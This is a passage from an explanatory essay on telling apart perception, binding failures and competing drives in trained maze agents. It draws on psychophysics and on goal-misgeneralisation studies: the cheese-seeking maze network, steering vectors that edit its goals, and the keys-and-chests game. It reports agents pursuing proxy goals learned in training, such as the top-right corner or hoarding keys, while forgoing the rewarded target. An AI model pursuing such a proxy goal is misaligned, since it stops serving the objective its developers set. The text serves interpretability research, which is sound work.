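The two scenes have the same representation, so no later layer can tell them apart. This problem, called the superposition catastrophe, occurs only when there is more than one object. Likewise, a yellow object in the corner and a red one elsewhere would have the same representation as a red object in the corner and a yellow one elsewhere.

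Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) say in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* that feedforward convolutional networks lack any concept of an object. These networks process each image separately by applying small filters across it. The maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a network of this kind, with no memory between images.

An agent may not need a concept of an object to bind attributes correctly, though. A convolutional layer keeps a map of where each filter responded, so a filter for yellow connects yellow to a place, and a filter for yellow diagonal edges connects colour to shape. Binding errors are a risk mainly in later layers, which combine information from all over the image.

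Training can also force a network to keep track of which attributes belong together. The original maze agent learned to reach a yellow line in random places, which required it to represent where the yellow was. Its test scene, a yellow gem and a red line, contained the same four attributes as a yellow line and a red gem. An agent that registered those attributes without binding them would have had no reason to prefer the gem, so the 89% figure is evidence that this agent did bind colour to place. An agent that always found yellow in the same corner during training did not need to learn where the yellow was.

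### Measuring binding inside a network

Researchers can also look for binding inside the network. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define it in terms of information. Let F be the list of features present in a scene, O the list of objects present (each a combination of features) and Z the network's internal representation. The binding information in Z is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

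where H(O) is the uncertainty about which objects are present, measured in bits, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing Z. Part of this information could come just from knowing the features, so they also define a stricter measure:

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

Suppose a scene is equally likely to contain either a red apple and a green pear or a green apple and a red pear. Both scenes have the same features, so knowing the features leaves one bit of uncertainty about the objects. A network supplies that bit if it binds color to shape perfectly, and none of it if it only registers which features are present.

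Huang and colleagues estimated these quantities with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations, while the network itself stays fixed. Theirs predicted which of 64 coloured shapes were present in images containing 18 of them. The network was DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and keeps a list of numbers (a token) for each patch and another for the whole image. The probes recovered these shares of the total:

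| Tokens | Probe | Binding information | Beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Whole image | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Whole image | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patches | Attention, then quadratic | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The patches carry almost all the information about which colour goes with which shape, and the whole-image token carries less than half. This fits the idea that networks lose this binding information when they summarise.

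The table also shows why linear probes are not enough. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations. If the activations encode colour and shape separately, the presence of a red circle depends on their product, which a weighted sum can't express. Adding separate values for each feature fails at negative patterning for the same reason. A researcher who tried only a linear probe would have concluded that the whole-image token contains almost no binding information beyond the features. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier studies describing vision-language models as "bags of words" relied mostly on linear probes. A probe's error can only overstate the remaining uncertainty, so a weak probe makes binding look worse than it is.

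Binding also depended on how clearly the objects appeared in the image. As the camera rose and the objects hid each other less, the share of binding information beyond features increased from 45.0% to 58.7%. In another model, CLIP, higher image resolution increased this share from 47.7% to 56.4% on a set of coloured shapes.

These results concern large models trained on images, not small agents trained on reward. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that a probe measures information available in a network, which the network may not use. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that an agent binds attributes correctly when it chooses. A strong probe that fails at the last layer before the agent chooses an action is more informative. Huang and colleagues prove that later layers cannot add binding information, so testing one layer at a time would show where it disappears.

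### Agents trained from pixels

There is little evidence on binding in agents that learn from pixels, and the closest results are about robustness more broadly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports that deep agents perform much worse in simpler or slightly changed versions of their training games. Binding failure is unlikely to explain the drop in simpler scenes, since fewer objects leave fewer ways to mix up their attributes. The agents seem more likely to have depended on details that the simpler versions lack.

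The method in that paper suggests a useful test. It masks every pixel that doesn't belong to an object before the image reaches the agent's network. In the yellow-object maze, a researcher could blank out the background texture while keeping the walls. If the agent then began reaching yellow objects outside the corner, the texture had probably been hiding them.

### Separating perception from decision

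An agent that ignores yellow objects elsewhere may not perceive them as yellow, or it may perceive them correctly and not go to them. Psychologists face the same ambiguity in people's judgements. Ashby and Townsend (1986) developed general recognition theory to address it in *Varieties of perceptual independence*. The theory extends signal detection theory, which treats every judgement as a noisy perception followed by a decision.

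Each time an object appears, it produces a point in a space of perceived values, here its perceived yellowness and its perceived position. Repeated presentations of the same object produce a cloud of points. Boundaries divide the space into regions, and the region in which a point falls determines the response. Two properties matter most here:

- Colour is perceptually separable from position if the distribution of perceived yellowness is the same in the corner as elsewhere, for yellow objects and for red ones.
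- Colour is decisionally separable from position if the agent applies the same cut-off for calling something yellow wherever it lies.

If a network recognises colour only in the corner, its representation of colour is not perceptually separable from position. *Linking signal detection theory and encoding models to reveal independent neural representations* notes that asking whether a representation stays the same when an object moves is equivalent to asking whether the representation is perceptually separable from position.

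To measure how well an agent tells yellow from red, we need H, how often it reports "yellow" for a yellow object, and F, how often it does so for a red one. Its sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. These invented figures show why both rates are necessary:

| Where the object lies | "Yellow" for a yellow object | "Yellow" for a red object | d′ |
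|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 |
| Elsewhere, colour poorly perceived | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Elsewhere, higher cut-off for "yellow" | 0.50 | 0.005 | 2.58 |

In both lower rows, the agent recognises about half of the yellow objects elsewhere. Its response to red objects distinguishes poor perception from a stricter cut-off.

#### What data the theory needs

Choice rates depend on both what the agent perceives and what it wants, so the theory needs reports that don't depend on what the agent wants. If we treat "goes to the object" as a report of "yellow" and apply the formula to the worked table, d′ is 2.56 in the corner and 0 elsewhere. This looks like a perceptual failure, but an agent with perfect vision and a conjunctive goal would produce the same table.

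The standard experiment shows the four objects one at a time and asks the subject to identify each, with one response per object. The results form a four-by-four table called a confusion matrix. A maze agent doesn't name what it sees, so a researcher would have to train a probe on its network or teach the agent four new responses. A probe shows which objects could be identified from the network's activations. Teaching new responses may change how the network perceives the objects unless the researcher holds the earlier layers fixed.

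The data must also contain errors. *Testing Separability and Independence of Perceptual Dimensions with General Recognition Theory* (Soto, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) recommends excluding participants who perform at chance or almost perfectly, and making the task harder if necessary, for instance by lowering the contrast. For an agent, that could mean using smaller objects or adding noise, equally in the corner and elsewhere.

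Even then, four objects are not enough to test decisional separability if the boundaries are straight lines. Ashby and Soto explain in *Multidimensional Signal Detection Theory* that, in this case, any model of a two-by-two experiment that violates decisional separability has an equivalent that satisfies it and makes the same predictions. They describe three ways around this, some better suited to agents than others.

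One option is to use three levels of each feature, such as yellow, orange and red at three distances from the corner. The nine-by-nine matrix then has 72 independent entries, enough to fit the full model's 49 parameters. People find nine responses hard to learn and may need several days of training, but this is less of an obstacle for an agent. Another option is to swap the response keys at the end and see whether accuracy drops. This works if you can tell participants about the swap, but it is hard to see how to do it with an agent that can't receive instructions.

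The remaining option is to fit one model to many participants at once, which Soto and colleagues recommend for people. This assumes that all participants perceive the objects the same way and differ only in their decisions and in how much attention they give each feature. Agents trained from different seeds may well violate this assumption, because many of the maze agents differed in the colour channel they used.

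### The swapped scene

Binding failures have a more direct test, which doesn't require reports. Put a red object in the corner and a yellow one elsewhere, and compare this with a matching scene that has the yellow object in the corner and the red one elsewhere. Both scenes contain yellow, red, an object in the corner and an object elsewhere, and only the assignment of colours to places differs. With an exit available in every scene, four agents that all produce the worked table would do the following:

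| Agent | Matching scene | Swapped scene | Red in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants yellow, perceives it only in the corner | Yellow object | Exit | Exit |
| Wants yellow, assumes any yellow is in the corner | Yellow object | Red object | Exit |
| Wants only a yellow object in the corner | Yellow object | Exit | Exit |
| Wants any yellow object when something is in the corner | Yellow object | Yellow object | Exit |

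Going to the red object in the swapped scene is the agent's equivalent of reporting a blue B. The scene with two red objects is the control, because it contains no yellow for the agent to misassign. If the agent goes to the corner object equally often in both scenes, it simply goes to the corner when two objects are present. The rate at which it goes to the red corner object in the swapped scene, minus the rate in the control, measures how often it misassigns yellow.

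Testing only the matching scene would miss some binding failures. An agent that assumes the yellow object is in the corner will always be right in that scene, however poorly its network binds, so its mistake shows up only in the swapped scene. An agent that guesses at random which object is yellow will go to each object about half the time in both scenes, so either scene is enough to detect the problem.

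*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) applies the same idea to vision models. A model is shown two shapes side by side and must pick the image with the same shapes in the same places. Some of the wrong images show the two shapes swapped. The correct image shares no colours with the original, so the model can't find it by matching colours. Similarly, the objects in a maze should have the same shape and size, so that the swapped scene differs from the matching one only in which object has which colour.

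### One object against several

If a network is bad at binding attributes to the right objects, it should make errors with several objects that it doesn't make with one. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a vision-language model described scenes less accurately as more of the objects shared features. But extra objects can also make the target harder to detect. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses two tasks that help separate these problems. In one, a small target lies among 10 to 50 other objects, some with its colour and some with its shape, but only the target has both. The other removes the colour cues, so the model only has to find a shape among many objects.

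The extra objects should be ones that the maze agent ignores when they appear alone. If adding them makes the agent choose a yellow object less often, whatever the extras look like, they are probably obscuring it. If only extras with the same shape as the yellow object have this effect, binding is the more likely problem.

### Spacing

The distance between objects is another clue to whether the agent is mixing up their attributes. People generally make more illusory conjunctions when items are closer together, though Treisman and Schmidt did not find this. Huang and colleagues describe a vision-language model that, when asked about one block of a visual puzzle, combined parts of two neighbouring blocks. It made far fewer such errors when it received the blocks as separate images.

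A researcher could therefore place a red object right next to the yellow one, then several squares away. If the agent goes to the red object more often when the two are close, it may be making a binding error, or it may be bumping into the red object on its way to the yellow one. Replacing the red object with an invisible one in the same square shows how much of the effect is accidental.

### Larger and recoloured objects

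The swapped scene doesn't distinguish an agent that can't detect yellow outside the corner from one whose goal doesn't include yellow objects there, since both take the exit. Making the object larger helps tell them apart. If the rate for a yellow object outside the corner rises from 0.10 to 0.80 while the rate for a red one stays at 0.10, the agent's goal already included yellow objects there, but it had been failing to detect them. If both rates rise, the larger object may be harder to avoid.

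A rate that doesn't rise is weaker evidence. The agent may store a template that includes the original size, which the researcher can check by testing whether the larger object is also less attractive in the corner. Or the network may be unable to detect objects outside the corner at any size. A rise doesn't show whether the original problem was detection, discrimination or binding, because higher resolution improved binding in CLIP.

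A researcher can test which colour channels the agent uses by offering it the same object in pure red, green, blue and white. If a green object attracts the agent as much as a yellow one and a red object doesn't, the agent probably relies on the green channel.

The background alone could also produce an interaction between colour and position. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the maze textures were unevenly distributed over the three channels, which can make an object more visible in one channel than another. If the floor in the corner differs from the floor elsewhere, colour may be easier to read in one place. Using the same plain floor throughout removes that difference, but the choice of floor matters. When they replaced the textures with grey, the difference between red and green lines disappeared, but many more agents lost their ability to navigate.

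## Are two separate drives competing?

An agent with separate drives towards yellow things and towards the corner can show an interaction even if it sees every object correctly and places no value on the combination of the two. This is because the drives can favour different places, and the choice rate then depends on how the agent resolves the conflict.

### Two ways to resolve a conflict

Under one simple rule, the agent follows the stronger drive and the weaker one has no effect. Suppose the drives toward yellow objects and toward the corner are equally strong, and the exit attracts the agent less than either. Suppose also that the agent touches an object in 90% of episodes when heading for it and in 10% when not. The agent heads for any object in the corner, so the rate there is 0.90 for both colors. When a red object lies elsewhere, the agent heads for the empty corner and touches the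 object only by accident, so the rate is 0.10. When a yellow object lies elsewhere, the agent picks at random between the object and the corner, so the rate is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.50.

| | In the corner | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Red | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The interaction contrast is (0.90 − 0.50) − (0.90 − 0.10) = −0.40 in rates and about −2.2 in log-odds, whereas the contrast in the original worked table was positive.

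If the drives are unequal, the table can hide one of them. An agent whose yellow drive is stronger goes to the yellow object elsewhere in 90% of episodes, so its table matches that of an agent that accepts either feature. An agent whose corner drive is stronger goes to that object in only 10% of episodes, so its table shows no effect of colour, even though the agent would go to yellow objects if something blocked its way to the corner.

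The other simple rule is that the pulls add. Each place has a value equal to the sum of whatever attracts the agent there, and the agent chooses between the object, the empty corner and the exit with the softmax formula:

p(object) = e^(value of object) / (sum of e^(value) over all the options)

If yellow and the corner are worth 2.2 each, and a plain red object and the exit are worth 0, the rates are 0.99 for yellow in the corner, 0.47 for yellow elsewhere, 0.90 for red in the corner and 0.09 for red elsewhere. These are close to the rates under the other rule, and their contrast is −0.29. In log-odds, however, the contrast is exactly zero, because the empty corner draws the agent away from yellow and red objects and lowers the log-odds of both by the same amount. Two drives can therefore compete without producing any interaction in log-odds, so a log-odds contrast of −2.2 is some evidence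 that the stronger drive wins outright.

### How a strong exit can mimic a conjunctive goal

Neither of these agents produces the original worked table, in which the agent goes to the object only when it has both features. But adding drives can come very close if the exit is attractive enough, as the earlier example of a floor showed. Let yellow and the corner be worth 4.4 each and the exit 6.6. Leaving the empty corner aside, the log-odds of going to the object are +2.2 with both features, −2.2 with either one and −6.6 with neither. The rates are 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.001, which match the worked table except in the last cell. (Counting the empty corner as an option lowers the rate for yellow elsewhere from 0.10 to 0.09.)

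Accidental contact in 10% of episodes would make the three low rates roughly 0.18, 0.19 and 0.10, and 100 episodes per cell are too few to distinguish those rates reliably.

Drives that follow the stronger-wins rule cannot produce the pattern in the worked table. Their pulls never combine, so an exit that beats each drive on its own also beats the two together when both lead to the same place. If two drives are behind the table, their pulls must at least partly add.

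As before, a less attractive exit separates two adding drives from a conjunctive goal. These are the rates before and after the exit becomes worth 4.4 less to each agent:

| Object | Two drives, good exit | Two drives, poor exit | Conjunctive goal, good exit | Conjunctive goal, poor exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, in the corner | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| Yellow, elsewhere | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
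| Red, in the corner | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Red, elsewhere | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

When the exit is poor and a red object lies elsewhere, the agent with two drives goes to the empty corner. Its contrast in rates changes from 0.71 to −0.36 although its drives stay the same. Its contrast in log-odds is zero in both cases.

### Pulls that grow with nearness

So far each drive has had a fixed strength, but an animal's drives change in strength as it moves. The psychologist Neal Miller published the classic work on this in 1944. According to the encyclopedia entry *Miller, Neal Elgar*, he trained hungry rats to run down a short alley for food and then gave them an electric shock at the goal. On later trials the rats tended to run part of the way and stop, and they stopped farther from the goal if the shock had been stronger.

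Miller explained this with two gradients. He assumed that the tendencies to approach the food and to avoid the shock both grow as the rat gets nearer, but that avoidance grows faster. For example, suppose that at distance d the pull towards the food is 10 − d and the push away from it is 16 − 3d. Far from the food, the pull is larger and the rat advances. At d = 3 both equal 7 and the rat stops, since any step forward would make the push larger than the pull. A stronger shock might raise the push to 20 − 3d, which would move the stopping point back to d = 5.

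Avoidance may not always have the steeper gradient. *Expectancy, value and psychological distance* argues that distance affects several components of motivation differently and discusses whether the steeper avoidance gradient is necessary. With an artificial agent, a researcher can measure both slopes instead of assuming them.

An approach-avoidance conflict would lower the choice rate, because an agent that stops short of an object never reaches it. Suppose yellow attracts the agent, but something about the object's location repels it, such as a floor texture it mistakes for a wall. The researcher would record a low choice rate outside the corner, but the agent would spend the episode hovering a few squares from the object.

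Two attractive targets produce a different kind of conflict. If both pulls grow with nearness, a step towards the yellow object strengthens its pull and weakens the corner's, so the agent's first move tends to determine which target it reaches. The agent should therefore hesitate only near the point where the two pull about equally hard. *Miller (1944) revisited* (Boyd, Robinson and Fetterman, 2011) reports three experiments, with 291 participants in total, in which people moved more slowly when resolving conflicts about avoiding undesirable things than conflicts about approaching desirable ones.

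### Can one quantity explain the behaviour?

If the agent has two drives, one number per scene should not be enough to describe how it responds. State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, tests this. The researcher measures two aspects of behaviour in each of several conditions and plots one against the other. The points all fall on a single curve if only one underlying quantity varies across the conditions, but they can fill an area if two or more vary.

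Here is how it could work for two drives. The researcher moves a yellow object and an empty corner nearer to the agent or further away, and records how often the agent reaches each one before taking the exit. In this invented example, a nearby target is worth 2.1 more than the exit and a distant one 2.1 less:

| Scene | Reaches yellow object | Reaches corner |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow near, corner far | 0.88 | 0.01 |
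| Both near | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Yellow far, corner near | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Both far | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At least two quantities, for instance the strengths of the two drives, must vary to explain how often the agent reaches the yellow object and the corner. When both targets are far away, the agent reaches each less often than when both are near. A change in the agent's preference for the yellow object over the corner could not lower both rates, because as that preference falls, the agent reaches the yellow object less and the corner more. That preference alone could explain only the scenes in which at least one target is near.

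The test depends only on the order of the rates, so it avoids the dispute about whether to use rates or log-odds. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* notes that many results that psychologists had taken as evidence for separate processes disappear under state-trace analysis, because they depended on a linear link between the hidden quantity and the measurement.

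The argument from the table assumes that each rate moves in one direction as the preference changes. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, show that this assumption can fail. In one standard model of how people sort objects into categories, moving attention from one dimension to the other steadily improves performance on one task, while performance on another task first rises and then falls. Plotted against each other, the two performances form a single curve that bends back, although only one quantity has changed. They recommend dropping the assumption and asking whether the points lie on a curve of any shape or fill an area. This is hard to judge with people, who can complete only so many conditions, but easier with an agent, which a researcher can run at hundreds of combinations of distances.

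Ashby and Bamber also warn that the method counts how many quantities vary, not how many systems produce them. Suppose a researcher measures how often the agent chooses one object when an exit is nearby and when it is distant, and both rates depend only on the object's total value. Two drives that add to give that total would put every point on one curve, just as one drive would.

Points on several curves need not mean that two systems are competing to control behaviour. *State-trace analysis* reports simulations with small neural networks in which changing only the learning rate of one type of network gave points on several curves. Agents that differ in their training settings should therefore not share a plot, because differences between them may look like a second drive.

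### The network that looked for cheese

The best-known candidate for competing drives in a trained agent is a maze-solving network from Langosco and colleagues' experiments on goal misgeneralisation. During training, the agent earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. At test, when the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied this network in detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which is small by current standards, but it remains one of the few agents in which researchers have looked for separate goals both in behaviour and inside the network.

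#### Predicting where the agent goes

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to any square. In many mazes, the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate at one point, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had cheese outside the training region. They fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese.

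Three distances gave stable results, and the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was larger:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

With these three distances, the regression predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese gave 71.4%, so the distances removed a bit more than a third of the errors. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others left it near 82%.

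Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several context-dependent goals. They repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, using about 550 mazes for each. The number of steps to the cheese and the distance from the cheese to the corner each had the same effect in all 13. A greater straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese reduced cheese-seeking in nine networks, had no effect in three and increased it in one.

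#### A switch or a contest?

Mini and colleagues reasoned that if features of the maze predict where the agent goes, its choice of goal depends on context and is not random. That is a fair argument against random choice, but two competing drives whose strengths vary gradually would also make the agent's choices predictable. If the pull of the cheese weakens with distance while the corner keeps attracting the agent, it will go to nearby cheese and ignore distant cheese without its goal changing.

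The regression has the same form as a model in which drives add, because it gives the log-odds of reaching the cheese as a constant plus a separate contribution from each distance. None of the regressions in the paper or its appendices includes a product of two distances, so none tested for an interaction. A product term would help distinguish the two accounts. If the agent switches to a corner goal whenever the cheese is too far from the corner, extra steps to the cheese should make no difference in those mazes. If two drives compete by adding, each extra step should lower the log-odds by about the same amount wherever the cheese is.

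Peli Grietzer, who did the behavioural statistics for the project, reported in a separate post that the effects of distance looked smooth, without jumps or thresholds. This favours competition, because a switch that flips at a fixed distance would produce a jump. But the data came from one run in each maze, so a sharp switch at a different distance in each maze could also look smooth after pooling. His team got better evidence by editing mazes by hand. When they lengthened the route to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, the agent became reliably less likely to take the first step towards it.

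Looking at the first step also avoids the problem that a longer route gives the agent more chances to go wrong, even if its drive toward the cheese is just as strong.

Other evidence counts against the simplest version of competition, in which the cheese and the corner each have a fixed value that shrinks with every step needed to get there. In that case, only the number of steps should matter, but straight-line distances mattered as well. The evidence is much stronger for the distance from the cheese to the corner than for the distance from the decision square to the cheese. The latter correlates at 0.886 with the number of steps, and when Peli Grietzer repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs, dropping it did not reduce accuracy.

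A more flexible version of competition can explain even that. Suppose the corner drive rewards all progress towards the corner, not just arrival. Both drives then favour cheese near the corner, but only one favours cheese far from it. In the same post, Grietzer describes a utility function of roughly this kind that would explain the two strongest effects, although he doubts it would survive detailed testing. He prefers to describe the network's decisions as coalitions between submodules whose influence varies with the situation. That is close to competing drives whose strengths depend on context.

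The team's first forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports a regression with four distances in which the agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the decision square was further from the corner. The team had predicted the opposite, because such mazes look less like the ones in training. Graded competition predicts the observed result, since a distant corner should attract the agent less. But this is weak support, because the effect had the opposite sign when the team fitted that distance alone, and the later analysis treats it as a statistical artefact.

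The behaviour fits two drives of varying strength at least as well as a switch between goals. Cheese attracts the agent outside the corner, so a is positive in the value formula. The agent heads for the corner region even when there is no cheese, so b is positive too. The missing product terms would have been a first step towards estimating d.

However, two targets may not fully explain the agent's behavior. In some mazes it went to neither the cheese nor the corner. The regression recorded only whether the agent reached the cheese, so it counted these runs the same as runs that ended in the corner.

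#### Looking inside the network

Mini and colleagues also looked for the goals inside the network. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By eye, they identified 11 channels whose values follow the location of the cheese.

To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced the values in them with values from a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mostly through the location of the cheese.

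Another control gave a less clear result. Averaged over all squares in 30 mazes, replacing the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. So the 11 channels had a larger effect than random ones even when the cheese was in the same place, perhaps because they also carry other information.

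Setting one number in one channel to a high value often steered the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average probability of each step along the route to a chosen square was 0.647 with this edit and 0.695 with an edit to all 11 channels. Moving real cheese to the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. Steering also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, as we would expect if a pull towards the corner remained.

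The most relevant experiments for competing drives used two vectors. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by running the network on a maze with cheese, running it on the same maze without cheese and subtracting the second set of internal values from the first. They computed a "top-right vector" in a similar way, from a maze with an open path to the extreme top-right corner and the same maze without one. They then added or subtracted the vectors while the agent was moving, with these results at the decision squares of 100 mazes:

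| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | No effect on moves towards the cheese | Far fewer moves towards the cheese |
| Top-right | More moves towards the corner | No fewer moves towards the corner |

In an example maze, subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects. This suggests that the network has at least partly separate machinery for the two targets. But if the vectors controlled the strength of each drive, reversing their signs should have produced the opposite effects, and it didn't.

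Subtracting the cheese vector often made the agent behave as if the cheese were not there, though not in every maze. The vector worked in another maze only if the cheese lay within about two squares of its original position, so it seems to hide the cheese at one location. Adding it does nothing because the network can already see the cheese. Subtracting the vector therefore removes one target and shows that the agent has somewhere else to go without it, but it does not show how the network weighs the two targets when both are visible.

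#### A follow-up on the same network

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, examined a later layer, where channels seem to push the agent in particular directions. Channel 121 is highly active when the agent should go up to reach cheese in the training region. If the cheese is elsewhere, the channel is often active when the route to the corner leads up. In mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the channel was highly active, the agent still went up about 95% of the time and usually missed the cheese.

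In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, switching this channel off raised the share in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The project's hypothesis is that many such components each push for a direction, and that these pushes compete. Later layers would add up the pushes on each side, and the agent would go to the cheese if the total in that direction were larger.

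The experiment shows that one component pushes the agent up and that this is often unhelpful. It doesn't show how the later layers combine the pushes, or that each component belongs to one drive. A similar channel for moving right was active for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others, so the two drives may share these late components.

### Testing for competing drives

#### Take away one target

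If an agent has two separate drives, each should work without the other. A researcher can remove the object and see whether the agent goes to the empty corner, then wall off the corner and see whether it goes to a yellow object placed elsewhere. The exit should be poor or missing in both scenes, because the agent may prefer a good exit to either target alone. An agent with a conjunctive goal should pursue neither target.

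An agent that goes to an empty corner while a yellow object lies elsewhere could have either a corner drive or a binding failure. If nothing in the scene is yellow, an agent with a corner drive should still go to the corner, whereas one with a binding failure should stop favoring it.

#### Find the exchange rate

Two competing drives should have an exchange rate, which a researcher can measure in steps, as with full and partial matches. Suppose a target's value falls by a factor γ with each step needed to reach it, and let Y and C be the values of the yellow object and the corner on arrival. An agent that is m steps from the yellow object and n steps from the corner should choose each equally often when Y·γ^m = C·γ^n, which gives

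m − n = ln(Y/C) / ln(1/γ)

If yellow is worth twice as much as the corner and γ is 0.95, the agent should be indifferent when the yellow object is about 13.5 steps further away than the corner. If the difference stays at about 13.5 steps when both targets are nearer or further away, two drives with fixed values explain the choices. If the difference changes when the yellow object lies closer to the corner, the value of yellow depends on position, and the drives are not separate.

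An agent that switches goals has no such exchange rate. While its goal is the corner, a yellow object one step away should not divert it. The distance to the corner is just as informative and easier to overlook. If the drives compete, moving the corner further away should make the agent more likely to go to the yellow object, even when nothing about the object changes.

#### Look for signs of conflict

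People in a motivational conflict typically go back and forth, as the textbook page *Motivational conflicts* explains. To look for this in an agent, the researcher can count its reversals and divide the length of its path by the length of the shortest route to where it ended up. Agents also turn around at random, so the researcher should compare these measurements with ones from the same maze containing only one target. If two drives compete, reversals and detours should be most common when the targets attract the agent about equally, and rarer as one target is moved farther away.

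Once an agent has passed the decision square on its way to the cheese, every step brings the cheese nearer and takes the corner further away. An agent with fixed values should therefore favour the cheese more with each step and turn back only by accident. An agent that regularly turns back must be changing its priorities as it moves. Peli Grietzer weakly suspected that the cheese network does this, and pointed out that data from decision squares alone cannot show it, because they capture only one moment in each maze.

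This network has no memory, so its action probabilities depend only on the current image. A researcher can therefore easily check whether the agent's priorities change along a route by placing it on every square of the maze and recording where it would go next. If the agent would move towards the cheese from one square and back again from the next, it will oscillate between them, as it would in an approach-avoidance conflict. If every square past the decision square leads on to the cheese, the agent's priorities are stable along that route, whichever rule its drives follow.

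## What changes when one of the features is a number?

Number is a property of a set of gems, whereas colour and position are properties of each gem. An agent therefore can't reach four gems the way it reaches a yellow gem, because it has to reach them one at a time and may stop early. The researcher also has to specify which set the number describes. The same maze may hold six items, four gems, three gems in one room and two gems in the nearest group, and an agent's behaviour could depend on any of these numbers. The number also changes during the test as the agent collects gems. For example, taking one gem from a group of four leaves three.

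Take an agent that prefers the larger group when the items are gems but not when they are lines. Each scene has an exit and one group of either one or four items, all gems or all lines. The choice rate is now the share of episodes in which the agent reaches any item in the group before the exit:

| | Four items | One item |
|---|---|---|
| Gems | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Lines | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The interaction contrast is (0.95 − 0.50) − (0.27 − 0.27) = 0.45. An agent with no interest in number could produce every figure in the table, so the contrast doesn't show that the agent wants many gems. Suppose each gem is worth 1 to the agent, each line 0 and the exit 1, and the values of the items in a group add up. The log-odds of going to the group are then 4 − 1 = 3 for four gems, 1 − 1 = 0 for one gem, and −1 for any number of lines, which give the rates above.

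Shape and number can interact because number multiplies the value of an item. If a gem is worth g and a line is worth l, going from one item to four adds 3g for gems and 3l for lines, so the contrast in log-odds is 3(g − l). Any agent that likes one shape more than the other should therefore show an interaction, whereas an agent that valued only yellow would have a contrast of zero when the features were colour and position. With shape and number, the researcher has to ask whether the interaction is larger than the shape preference alone would produce.

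The four readings then take these forms:

- The agent has a goal for many gems, so four gems together are worth more to it than four times one gem.
- The agent's need for gems depends on something else. For example, gems may be useful only while there are locks for them to open.
- The agent pools its count over shapes or credits it to the wrong one. It goes to gems when it registers gems and a large number of items, even if the numerous items are lines. The scenes above can't reveal this because each contains only one shape.
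- The agent has a drive towards gems and another towards the nearest item of any shape. A larger group usually has a nearer item, which strengthens the second drive for both shapes, but that drive outweighs the exit only when the first one helps it.

### Keys and chests

The best-known experiment that varies numbers is the keys-and-chests game in Langosco and colleagues' 2022 paper, and it bears most on the second reading. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) described the game in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the same work. They adapted it from Heist, a game in the Procgen benchmark. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, and touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening chests earns reward.

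In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and at test there were twice as many keys as chests. The rules stayed the same, and only half of the keys could be useful at test. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes they tried to collect the keys shown in the inventory in the top right corner, and kept trying for the rest of the episode, leaving chests unopened.

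Koch and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. That strategy worked well in training, where an agent with a key was rarely far from a chest. They suggest that agents may learn it because keys give more frequent feedback than opened chests.

The experiment has gaps as evidence about number. The published results give the two proportions and a curve of average return, which was much lower at test than in training, but no counts of keys collected or chests opened. A lower return doesn't by itself show that the agent was after keys, because scarce chests also take longer to find. Collecting useless keys also lost the agent little reward. With the training discount of 0.999 per step, a detour of 100 steps reduces the value of the next chest by only about 10%. The episodes spent chasing the inventory are stronger evidence, because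 the agent gave up whole chests in them.

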